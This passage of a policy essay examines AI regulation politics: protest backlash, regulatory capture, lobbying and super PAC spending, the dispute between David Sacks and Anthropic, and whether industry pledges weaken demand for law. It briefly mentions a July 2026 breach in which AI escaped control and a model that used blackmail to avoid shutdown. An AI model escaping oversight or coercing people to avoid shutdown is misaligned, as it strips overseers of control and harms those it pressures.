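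This second result matters for AI because MIRI and Sanders have a radical agenda but use ordinary methods, such as books, meetings and bills. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that their demands will make audits more popular with the public. Legislators may react differently, as California's seem to have done when SB 53 followed SB 1047.

Markus Ostarek and co-authors (2024) studied a real protest, in which the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the motorway around London for several days in November 2022. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, had risen from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. The change is small, and there was no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about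 the protests, so something else in those weeks might have caused it. Both studies also measured support for organizations, and a voter can think better of Friends of the Earth without wanting a stricter climate law.

Extreme tactics can also reduce support for the movement that uses them, as Feinberg and Willer found in earlier experiments on actions such as blocking highways. A group might therefore help its moderate allies while losing support for its own demand, which would be a bad result for campaigners who think the moderate policy won't prevent a catastrophe.

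Warnings about extinction also seem to motivate people less than warnings about other harms from AI. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest, published a preregistered randomized trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to human relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These scores are relative, not percentages of participants willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

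Turnout suggests the same thing. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition is much easier than traveling to a march, and the trial took place before the July breach gave people a real example of AI escaping control. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about it without making them less worried about immediate harms. So campaigners who talk about extinction don't seem to distract people from other problems, even if few readers act.

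The trial tested which message gets members of the public to act, while ControlAI mostly talks to legislators, who can act alone. A campaign might sensibly use different arguments for each audience. But public anger about electricity bills won't necessarily lead to a law on superintelligence, and someone has to connect the two. Sanders tried to in March by putting safety, jobs and electricity prices in one bill.

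The best argument that extreme proposals cause backlash is now about party politics. Clark feared that such proposals would strengthen the opposition. Climate policy is a warning, since Republicans who had once backed carbon limits stopped doing so after 2010. Both sponsors who announced the superintelligence ban are from the left, and Trahan may advance her bill without Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the earlier version with her and has not agreed to her changes. But the issue has not yet split along party lines. Republican voters also dislike data centers, and Bannon wants superintelligence banned. If the issue does split that way, a Republican senator who supports mandatory audits will have to defend a position that her voters associate with Bernie Sanders.

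## How does participation become capture?

People on both sides of the debate distrust the developers who help write AI rules. Campaigners for regulation think the companies use their access to weaken bills. Some opponents of regulation think companies such as Anthropic ask for strict rules to shut out competitors. Both groups describe their concern as regulatory capture.

The older meaning of "capture" fits the second suspicion. In 1971 the economist George Stigler described how established companies may support strict regulation, such as licensing, because it keeps new competitors out. Later scholars extended the idea to rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases by defining capture as policy that goes against the public interest because industry influenced officials. By this definition, it isn't capture if senators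 fail to agree on an audit law for reasons of their own, or if a developer persuades them to fix wording that would have made the law unworkable.

Some definitions of capture are much broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that standard, every amendment Anthropic won to SB 1047 was capture, whether or not it improved the bill.

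The narrower definition is more useful, but someone has to decide what the public interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for AI regulation. Almost all wanted to prevent harm, but some also mentioned innovation, competitiveness or privacy. Someone who cares most about innovation could see the veto of SB 1047 as good government, while someone who worries about engineered pandemics could see it as capture.

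### Money, information and status

The most familiar route to capture is money and jobs, since companies can donate to politicians or hire their staff. One of Wei's experts recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer had gone to work for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. That may be a coincidence. But even the prospect of a job can affect policy, because a staffer who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to antagonize it.

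Both the right and the left complain about this revolving door. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, pointing out that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. An opinion piece in Common Dreams names two veterans of the Clinton years who now run policy at OpenAI.

A second route to capture is officials' dependence on the industry for information. A company can withhold facts, as OpenAI did when it disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, or it can show officials only its best examples. It can also overwhelm an agency with detail, though only one expert mentioned this, and Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite fewer sources than other groups when they comment on AI rules. Even if nobody lies, an agency that learns about testing mainly from developers will probably write rules about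 the dangers that developers already test for.

The third route, cultural capture, works through shared identity, friendships and status. Officials come to see an issue as the industry does because they know or admire the people in it. One expert described politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside critics as out of date and claim that only people who build AI understand it. Research on finance suggests that regulators came to identify with the banks before the 2008 crisis, but none of the experts thought this had happened with AI.

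Cultural capture may be a particular risk when a developer seems sincere. An official who believes that Anthropic's staff share her fears may check their claims less carefully than she would check Meta's.

### What 17 experts feared

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models at the time.

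Most feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, for example through exemptions for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, or rules that move duties from developers to the businesses that use their models. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One of the two argued that developers had no market to protect because they had not yet managed to sell their products successfully. This is out of date, since Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The other made an argument that is still good, that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

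The experts also said which channels of influence mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research |
| Information management | 9 | Keeping training data secret |
| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers as the only real experts |
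| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Experts gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments as examples of agenda-setting. One thought such announcements effectively set the agenda for regulation. State legislators later turned safety frameworks into law, which supports this view. Supporters of the developers cite this as their best evidence of good influence. Whether it was capture depends on whether legislators would otherwise have written something stricter. Wei and colleagues say that this kind of agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

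Another expert thought the appearance of industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. If so, a developer that publicly disagrees with its rivals makes capture less likely, whatever its motives.

The interviewer showed each expert a list of mechanisms and asked which were most relevant, so the answers partly reflect the list. The counts also record what experts perceive and don't measure how well each mechanism works. Anyone can hear an executive talk about China, but few people would know about a job offer, so experts may name agenda-setting more often simply because they see more of it. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, but there was very little AI regulation to capture at the time.

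### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for capture in 100 news articles. The team drew 25 at random from a collection shared among researchers. The other 75 were Reuters articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and two people labeled each article.

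The articles contained 249 instances in total, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and cases where companies ignored existing laws or interpreted them in their own favor. The most frequent argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15).

The study is useful as a catalog of tactics and of what journalists report about them. It can't show how common capture is or whether any tactic changed a rule, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure either. The results depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers collected themselves but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Labeling the articles also required a lot of judgment. Each article's two labelers initially chose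 exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, before settling their differences by discussion.

Many of the 27 mechanisms would not count as capture under Wei's definition. A company can break copyright law or exaggerate what its product can do without changing any policy. The list also includes governments repeating the industry's arguments. Some governments do this because a company persuaded them, but others wanted a large AI industry from the start. Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency, and they may be right, but their sample of articles can't establish that.

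### Lobbyists and super PACs

Lobbying disclosures measure effort more reliably than news reports do. Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year (Axios, *Tech lobbying watch*, 2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, all company records (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Meta spent far more, at $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

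Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first three quarters of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

These filings list the subjects of lobbying but not what the companies asked for. OpenAI's filing lists safety oversight, cybersecurity tests of its most advanced models and antitrust protection for companies that share information, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted more oversight or less. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, thinks the companies have lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for their business, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), but the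 filings don't contain enough detail to test this.

Spending on elections is much larger than spending on lobbying. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its funders include executives at OpenAI, the data company Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It had raised $140 million by July 2026, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams by a member of a group that campaigns against the super PAC. That is almost four times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

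The super PAC Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties and tries to defeat those who favor AI regulation. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost his primary for Congress in 2026. A candidate can lose for many reasons, but other legislators may decide that sponsoring a strict AI bill is dangerous. A super PAC can therefore narrow the range of acceptable policy without changing what voters think of AI policy, by making it politically riskier to support stricter rules.

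Anthropic funds a group on the other side, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation, but this is an exaggeration. Still, both sides use the same method. A legislator who wins with Anthropic's help may vote for stricter rules and still find it hard to investigate Anthropic.

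### The charge of market protection

Sacks has made the case against Anthropic most persistently. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he said that a federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses, and that new models would wait for approval while China moved ahead.

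Sacks next criticized Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which suggested that evaluators from groups like METR work inside AI companies. Townhall quotes him as responding, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." He also denied that METR was independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

Townhall columnist Erick Erickson says that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of his column. The column argues that an audit costs a large company little relative to its revenue but could seriously burden a start-up, whereas legal liability grows with the harm a product does. In his essay, Amodei asked for audits but, according to the column, did not mention liability. This criticism has some force, since Anthropic wanted liability in California's law in 2024 and then endorsed SB 53 without it.

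Amodei's main reply is that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Under the size thresholds in its June framework, for example, a start-up with ten employees would not have to pay for an audit.

This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. It is less convincing when applied to large rivals, especially Meta. A company that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can't recall them if a regulator later objects, so a regulator's power to withdraw dangerous models would restrict that company's business more than Anthropic's. Amodei says he wants rules that allow such models while addressing their particular risks, but that doesn't settle the details.

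The other reply to the charge of capture is independent auditing. Anthropic's framework proposes inviting outsiders to publish their disagreements with the developer, which a company that wanted to control the rules would be unlikely to do. But this reply holds only if the auditors are independent. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents after the July breach is weak evidence of how it would treat Anthropic. If Sacks is right about METR's ties, the law could bar auditors who share funders with the company they inspect, or a government agency could assign the auditors. His objection is a reason to regulate auditors more strictly, and Illinois has already set rules on their conflicts of interest.

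The charge that a coordinated slowdown would be a cartel is harder to dismiss, because companies that agree to slow down are agreeing to limit what they produce, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. Amodei acknowledges the problem and wants the government to mediate companies' discussions about slowing down, or at least make them possible. Congress could allow companies to share safety information under government supervision without letting them discuss prices or customers. The charge is stronger if the slowdown binds every developer, because that would protect the leaders' advantage. If only the largest developers had to slow down, smaller ones would catch up.

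Some people who oppose a central AI regulator doubt that companies are seeking protection from competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that block competitors. Its greater concern is that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, universities and media companies, would capture the regulator.

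Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make such accusations, and cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped justify deregulating rides for hire. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. His financial ties to the industry are a reason to check his claims, and the same is true of Anthropic.

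### Evidence that would separate the charges

If developers want weak rules, they should ask for different things than they would if they wanted to exclude rivals.

| Evidence | Sign of weakening the rules | Sign of excluding rivals | Sign of concern for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes requested to a bill | Lighter duties for all developers | Duties that mainly burden competitors | Duties that cost the developer itself money or time |
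| Size threshold | High enough to exempt the developer | Low enough to cover start-ups | Set by how dangerous a model could be |
| Choice of auditor | Each company picks its own | Auditors with ties to one company inspect the others | An outside body assigns auditors |
| Private requests | Softer than public statements | Harsher on competitors than public statements | The same as public statements |

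The public record contains more evidence that large developers have tried to weaken regulation than that they have tried to use it to keep out competitors. OpenAI and Google fought several of the strictest bills, and most of the changes Anthropic requested to SB 1047 would have lightened developers' duties. There is little evidence that any large developer has asked states to regulate start-ups.

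The two motives can coexist. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then avoids new costs, while its competitors have to pay to catch up. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits this description. Such a law can still benefit the public if the practices are good and careless companies have to adopt them. It becomes capture if the leading company's practices also become the most that anyone can ask for.

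The best evidence would be the requests companies make in private. Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The group says the documents show how technology companies used years of private pressure to reduce their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Comparable documents are harder to get from Congress because the US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it.

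### Would excluding the industry produce worse rules?

One response to the risk of capture is to keep AI companies at a distance from policymakers. Three people debated this in April 2026 in *Debatable*, a feature on the news site Semafor (Chalfant, 2026). Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, said that shutting the industry out would produce "ignorant policy" and that rules written without its technical knowledge would be obsolete almost immediately.

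Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a more careful version of the argument. He argued that governments know so little about AI that they often don't know which questions to ask, while companies know what new models can do and how well safety tests work. Rules that ignored that knowledge could fail or cause harm. But he thought that campaign money and the revolving door had destroyed much of the trust that cooperation requires.

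Jeff Hauser, director of the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, replied that AI companies should be the subjects of regulation "rather than its author". He did not want to exclude them, and said the government should obviously collect as much information from them as possible. Leamer's warning therefore doesn't apply to Hauser's position.

There is still dispute over who writes the rules once officials have the information. A government can require a developer to hand over its test results, question its engineers in public and then draft the rule without the developer. This reduces the industry's influence but does not remove it. The EU took a similar approach with its code of practice, which independent experts drafted, but Birhane and colleagues report that the drafts became weaker at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional.

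### Safeguards

Expertise inside government is probably the most valuable safeguard. An official who understands safety tests relies less on what companies tell her. She can also recognize a duty that is too weak to matter, or one that burdens only a company's rivals, so her knowledge helps against both kinds of capture. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding NIST, the US standards agency, and one of their experts wanted public investment in AI infrastructure.

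Many people with this expertise work for developers or would like to. Limiting which jobs officials can take after leaving government would help, but limits that are too strict may deter good candidates from joining. One expert added that government ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to recognize a conflict of interest. Training those offices would be cheap, and higher public salaries would give experts less reason to leave.

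Researchers and auditors also need independent funding. Universities often rely on AI companies for money and computing power. An AI ethics researcher recalled asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at a conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind. A large share had. Public grants and computing resources would make it easier for academics to study questions that companies would rather avoid. Such support would also help answer Sacks's complaint that Anthropic's investors fund the people who are supposed to judge the company.

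Disclosure of meetings is easier to arrange. Senior European Commission officials register their meetings with lobbyists, so outsiders know that 77 percent of their meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. American lobbying filings don't list meetings. The experts expected little from transparency alone, and one predicted that disclosing meetings would help only slightly. Disclosure would help more if companies also had to publish what they asked for, since reporters could then compare those requests with the companies' speeches and the final law.

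Civil society groups need to take part before anyone drafts a bill. An expert at a European think tank said this early stage may matter most because it determines what the law will look like. Later debates tend to focus on technical details, where companies have an advantage and a union or patients' group may struggle to take part. Funding such groups to hire their own technical staff would make their participation more than a formality. But wider consultation takes time, and AI models may change before it ends.

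None of these measures does much about status, and many of the experts saw no targeted way to stop officials from admiring the people they regulate. Some suggested recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds and warning them about the problem, but pressure from voters may work better. Birhane and colleagues give the example of public campaigning during the COVID-19 pandemic, which in 2021 helped push the US government to support a temporary waiver of trade rules that protected drug companies' patents.

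## Can participation weaken the demand for regulation?

A developer can reduce the pressure for a law without capturing any policymaker. Suppose its chief executive stands beside the president and promises to let outsiders test the company's models. A voter who worries about AI sees the news and concludes that the right people are dealing with it. She still favors regulation, but she stops writing to her senator. The senator has taken no money from the company, but he notices that the letters have stopped and works on housing instead.

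Legitimation is the credit that a company or a weak policy gains when industry and government visibly cooperate. It can happen even when everyone involved is honest and the company keeps its promise. It does harm only if the company's promise protects people less than the law they would otherwise have demanded. Legitimation also gives politicians who never wanted a law an excuse not to pass one. England's Responsibility Deal, for instance, let ministers show they were acting on alcohol without raising its price.

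Companies have a reason to want this effect. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a contest between a company and activists who can boycott it. When a regulator exists, the company restrains itself to head off public regulation, and the activists keep up their boycott to make regulation more likely. The model explains why a company might make a pledge, but only experiments can show whether pledges have the intended effect.

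### Plastic packaging and carbon taxes

The most direct test is *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), in which Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked participants how much they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary effort by companies and asked again. The description varied in whether the companies promised containers with 70 or 30 percent recycled content, and in whether all or only half of the companies in the industry took part.

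Even modest efforts made all three groups less supportive of strict rules, and the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised. Malhotra (2019) illustrates this by simulating the political outcome. With no voluntary effort, the side that wanted regulation won in 68 percent of cases. It won in 4 percent when every company made the demanding promise and in 16 percent when every company made the weak one. Promises by half the industry made only a slight difference. These percentages are shares of simulated cases, so the drops don't measure how many people changed their minds.

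If the same is true of AI, one developer's safety framework should do little to reduce demand for a law, while a weak pledge by every developer could reduce it a lot. A successful "race to the top" could therefore weaken demand for a law, because voters have most reason to think one is unnecessary when every rival has copied the leader's practices.

A second set of experiments tested whether offering a mild government policy reduces support for a stronger one. The behavioral scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) asked people about a carbon tax and a "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable energy unless they opted out. In their first study, of 201 people, 70 percent supported the tax when it was the only option. Support fell to 55 percent when the nudge was also offered, even though people could choose both.

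The other five studies helped explain the drop:

- In a study of 802 people, adding the energy nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent. Adding a nudge about retirement savings left support unchanged, so people weren't simply reluctant to approve two policies at once.
- Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, 76 percent supported the tax if they considered it first and 59 percent if they considered the nudge first.
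- Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.
- When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax returned to 72 percent, from 60 percent among people who had considered the nudge first without being told this. The nudge stayed just as popular.

In one study, however, the drop was small enough to have been due to chance, particularly when the researchers stressed how much the tax would cost.

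These experiments apply better to disclosure laws than to company pledges, because the nudge was a public policy. They suggest that a legislature that passes a weak AI law may find less support for a strong one, and that developers who ask for the strong law first could still get the weak one. But the experiments measured opinions in a single sitting, whereas legislators have years to discover that a law is too weak. Illinois legislators copied disclosure laws from California and New York and added audits, so a mild law doesn't always end demand for a stronger one.

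These results may not apply to AI for other reasons too. A carbon tax raises people's heating bills and a plastic ban changes how they shop, so both give people a motive to welcome an easier solution, but voters would barely notice the cost of an audit. People in the packaging experiment also learned exactly how many companies were taking part and what they had promised. Few voters know this about AI companies, and those who distrust the companies may not find a promise reassuring.

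### Critics in the room

People in AI ethics accused companies of something like legitimation years before the current debate about frontier models. In April 2019 the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which 52 experts had spent nine months writing. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, immediately called the guidelines "ethical white-washing" in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*.

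Metzinger's main complaint was that the group had dropped its "red lines", which would have ruled out some uses of AI regardless of their benefits. In slides for a European Parliament event a few weeks earlier, Metzinger (2019) had described the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated" and said their concrete recommendations lacked substance. He later told university leaders that companies cultivate debates about ethics to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, according to Times Higher Education. Yet in an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he also considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. Both judgments can be right, and weak guidelines may reassure people more when a distinguished group wrote them.

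Metzinger saw the negotiations himself, so he is a good witness to how the red lines disappeared. His theory fits later events less well. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the guidelines appeared, and the final Act bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The guidelines therefore didn't prevent binding rules. They may have delayed the Act, but the Commission might have taken just as long without the guidelines.

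Access Now, a digital rights organization, had a staff member in the same expert group. It also joined the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016. On joining, Access Now said that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and needed binding safeguards. It resigned in October 2020 after about a year, writing that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the partnership.

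Nonprofit and civic groups made up over half of the partnership's more than 100 members by then, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that it worked closely with companies to change their behavior. The partnership had also opposed the use of algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial, which suggests it was not a front for the industry. But it published its list of members and rarely said which of them had contributed to a position paper. Readers could see that Access Now was a member but not whether it had written a paper, opposed it or never read it, so a critic that stayed lent the partnership credibility even when it lost the argument.

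### Safety research as an argument for waiting

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, extend the charge from ethics committees to safety research. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how the makers of file-sharing programs used software design to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge think AI companies use technology in two such ways. One is to keep an activity outside existing law. In 2018, for example, Google and Mastercard used encrypted data to match online advertisements with purchases in shops, which let them say that neither company saw the personal information the other held. The other is to influence laws that don't exist yet, which Yew and Judge think companies do with AI safety research.

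Yew and Judge's main example is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. They say developers present these tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes voluntary safety frameworks look sufficient. Developers also call the science of testing "nascent", which makes binding rules look premature and more research look like the priority. Companies fund some of that research, and government institutes do some of it in partnership with them. The results make the tests look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for relying on voluntary frameworks. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has no fuel when it gets there.

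Both OpenAI and Anthropic have called the field nascent. Amodei wrote in 2024 that its nascency was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". His position is consistent, since a company can act on a rough test and replace it next month, while a legislature can't. But a test that is too immature to enforce shouldn't reassure the public either, so a developer that asks legislators to wait for better tests should be equally modest about what its own tests prove.

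Yew and Judge show that companies made this argument, but not how often it worked. It may have worked in part in California, where legislators softened SB 1047's penalties after Anthropic made the argument. But three states have since made safety frameworks compulsory, even though the practice could have served as a substitute for law.

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticizes the same period more sharply, saying that the industry had convinced the federal government to follow industry-centered expertise closely in regulating AI, and that much of the industry then fought even a narrow binding bill, SB 1047. That opposition is a better reason for suspicion than the word "nascent", because companies that see voluntary testing as preparation for a law should be less hostile to one.

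The same test can reveal a dangerous capability and help a company argue against a law. Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques fail to protect people. Testing less would make no sense, but governments could publish more of what they find. Yew and Judge point out that Britain's institute often keeps its results private, along with whether companies acted on them. In those cases, the public learns that the government is checking the models but not whether they passed.

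### Do extreme risks crowd out present ones?

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the focus on existential risk was again drawing attention away from "safety-critical risks that exist today", such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. She said the industry is more comfortable discussing a danger that may never occur than discussing surveillance, warfare or the environmental effects of data centers.

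The evidence is against the idea that warnings about superintelligence weaken public demand for regulation by distracting people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction in their experiments, and opposition to data centers remained strong through the 2026 midterms despite months of these warnings.

Shoker may be right about officials, whose time is more limited. The White House Accord, for example, doesn't address surveillance or warfare. But there is little reason to think Trump would have signed an agreement limiting military AI if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

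*AI Safety* (2024) applies the displacement claim to the EU's AI Act. In the 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people and appeared alongside health and fundamental rights. By December 2023, according to the paper, the wording had shifted toward the safety of AI, and harms to people from opaque systems had become a lower priority. The change in wording is weak evidence that anyone lost protection, because the Act kept its rules on uses such as screening job applicants when legislators added the rules on general-purpose models.

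Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a safety advocacy group, fears that AI could kill everyone. He disagrees with Shoker about that danger but has a similar complaint about the companies. He told the Associated Press that their talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will". Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's testing center, added that the companies were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that center. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. Its June proposal to let the government block releases supports this, although its September promise to host outside evaluators did not require government involvement.

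### Warnings and reassurance

Companies' public statements can also increase demand for regulation. Unlike a pledge, which can reassure people, a warning suggests that nobody is handling the problem. When Amodei says that competition could push his own company to cut corners, he gives voters a reason not to rely on its promises. Senator Sanders used executives' remarks about slowing down, and their earlier promises to pause, to argue for a ban that the executives had not requested.

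Polls don't show that pledges calmed the public. Pew's measure of concern about AI barely changed in the two years after companies made their 2023 commitments to the White House. But people can stay concerned and stop demanding a law, so these polls can't rule out legitimation. They also can't separate the effect of pledges from the effect of better models.

An experiment could test both claims at once. Researchers would describe the July 2026 breach to everyone and randomly assign people to five groups. One would read nothing more. The others would read a developer's warning, a pledge by one developer, a pledge by six, or the same pledge by six with a statement that it was no substitute for a law. If legitimation is the stronger effect, the pledge by six should reduce support for mandatory audits. If warnings raise demand, the group that read the warning should support audits more than the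 group that read nothing more. The group that read the pledge with the added statement matters most for developers, because the carbon tax experiments suggest that admitting a measure's limits could prevent the loss of support. Researchers should also ask whether people would change their vote over the issue, and repeat the experiment with legislative staff.

Officials' behavior would provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Researchers could count how often legislators in debates and hearings cite a pledge as a reason to wait and how often they cite one as a model for a bill. It would be especially telling if a legislator withdrew support for mandatory audits and gave the Accord as the reason.

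### Signs to look for in a pledge

A pledge is less likely to mislead the public if it has deadlines and outsiders can report when a company fails to keep it. Malhotra suggests having third parties audit companies and publicize their findings, because people otherwise respond to how many companies have joined rather than to what the companies do. The Accord has deadlines and outside auditors, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

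Another test of a company's promise is whether the company supports a law that would require it. OpenAI and Anthropic backed mandatory audits in Illinois before they promised audits at the White House. Google and Meta made the same White House promise two months after Illinois enacted a law that their trade groups had opposed. The two companies may object to state laws rather than to audits, as many companies say they do. If so, they could show it by lobbying for a federal audit bill as well as endorsing it publicly.

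Critics' participation is harder to interpret, because it can make the results look more balanced than the critics think they are, as happened with the EU's expert group and the Partnership on AI. It matters more whether critics can change the text, or at least publish a dissent alongside it.

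## What must a developer give up to keep its seat?

A developer keeps its access to officials partly by being useful and easy to deal with. To widen the range of acceptable policy, it also has to tell those officials things they would rather not hear, for example that an industry they rely on for growth might cause a catastrophe. Critics in the safety movement think Anthropic handled this conflict for years by not telling officials the unwelcome things. They have some evidence, but in 2026 the company accepted a costly public fight with the Trump administration.

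### An open question from a senator

In 2024 Jack Clark spoke on a panel moderated by Senator Cory Booker at the Hill & Valley Forum, where lawmakers and technology founders discuss national security. A critic later complained on a web forum that Clark answered Booker's open question about policy by saying his priority was getting the government to deploy AI. According to the critic, Clark did not mention human-level AI, extinction or models that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

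The Cognitive Revolution's *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power* largely confirms this. Booker told Clark to imagine he was a senator writing a bill to regulate AI. Clark said he would look for ways to "aggressively field experimental technology" in government departments. He also wanted a system for testing whether the technology worked, with more regulation if it kept failing, but he thought "the greatest risk is us not using it". Booker replied that he had expected a proposal for limits.

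Clark had raised one serious danger a few minutes earlier, when Booker asked where regulation was needed. He wanted tests to stop companies from unwittingly releasing something that would help a "non-state actor" do harm, which covers catastrophic risks such as a terrorist with a pathogen. But he added that existing laws and agencies could mostly handle everything else, and he didn't mention loss of control in either answer.

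Clark may simply have believed what he said. That year, in his reflections on GPT-2, he argued for modest requests and against licensing. However, Dario Amodei had given senators a different message in July 2023, when he testified with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). According to a forum critic of Anthropic, he warned that people might lose control of models and asked for a law requiring models to pass certain standards before deployment. That hearing was about oversight of AI, while much of the Hill & Valley panel was about competing with China. The difference fits the suspicion that Anthropic adjusted its message to its audience, though two appearances by two people don't establish a habit.

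The omission matters more because Clark told Axios (2024) in January 2024 that Anthropic generally wanted to be "quite honest brokers" who gather information and pass it on. Officials expect a lobbyist to leave things out, but if an honest broker doesn't mention a danger, they may assume it is small.

Clark seems to have decided later that the company had been too reserved. Willison's *Politico* (2025), a blog post about an interview with Clark, quotes Clark's promise that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" that year, especially about how fast powerful AI was arriving. Willison says he tends to ignore such predictions from companies that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but he made an exception for Clark because he admired Clark's newsletter. It is easier to be forthright about speed than about danger, since an official who wants to beat China will be glad to hear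 that powerful AI is close. Fortune (2025) described two Washington events that June where speakers talked constantly about the race with China. Nobody there was worrying about a new Anthropic model that had used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

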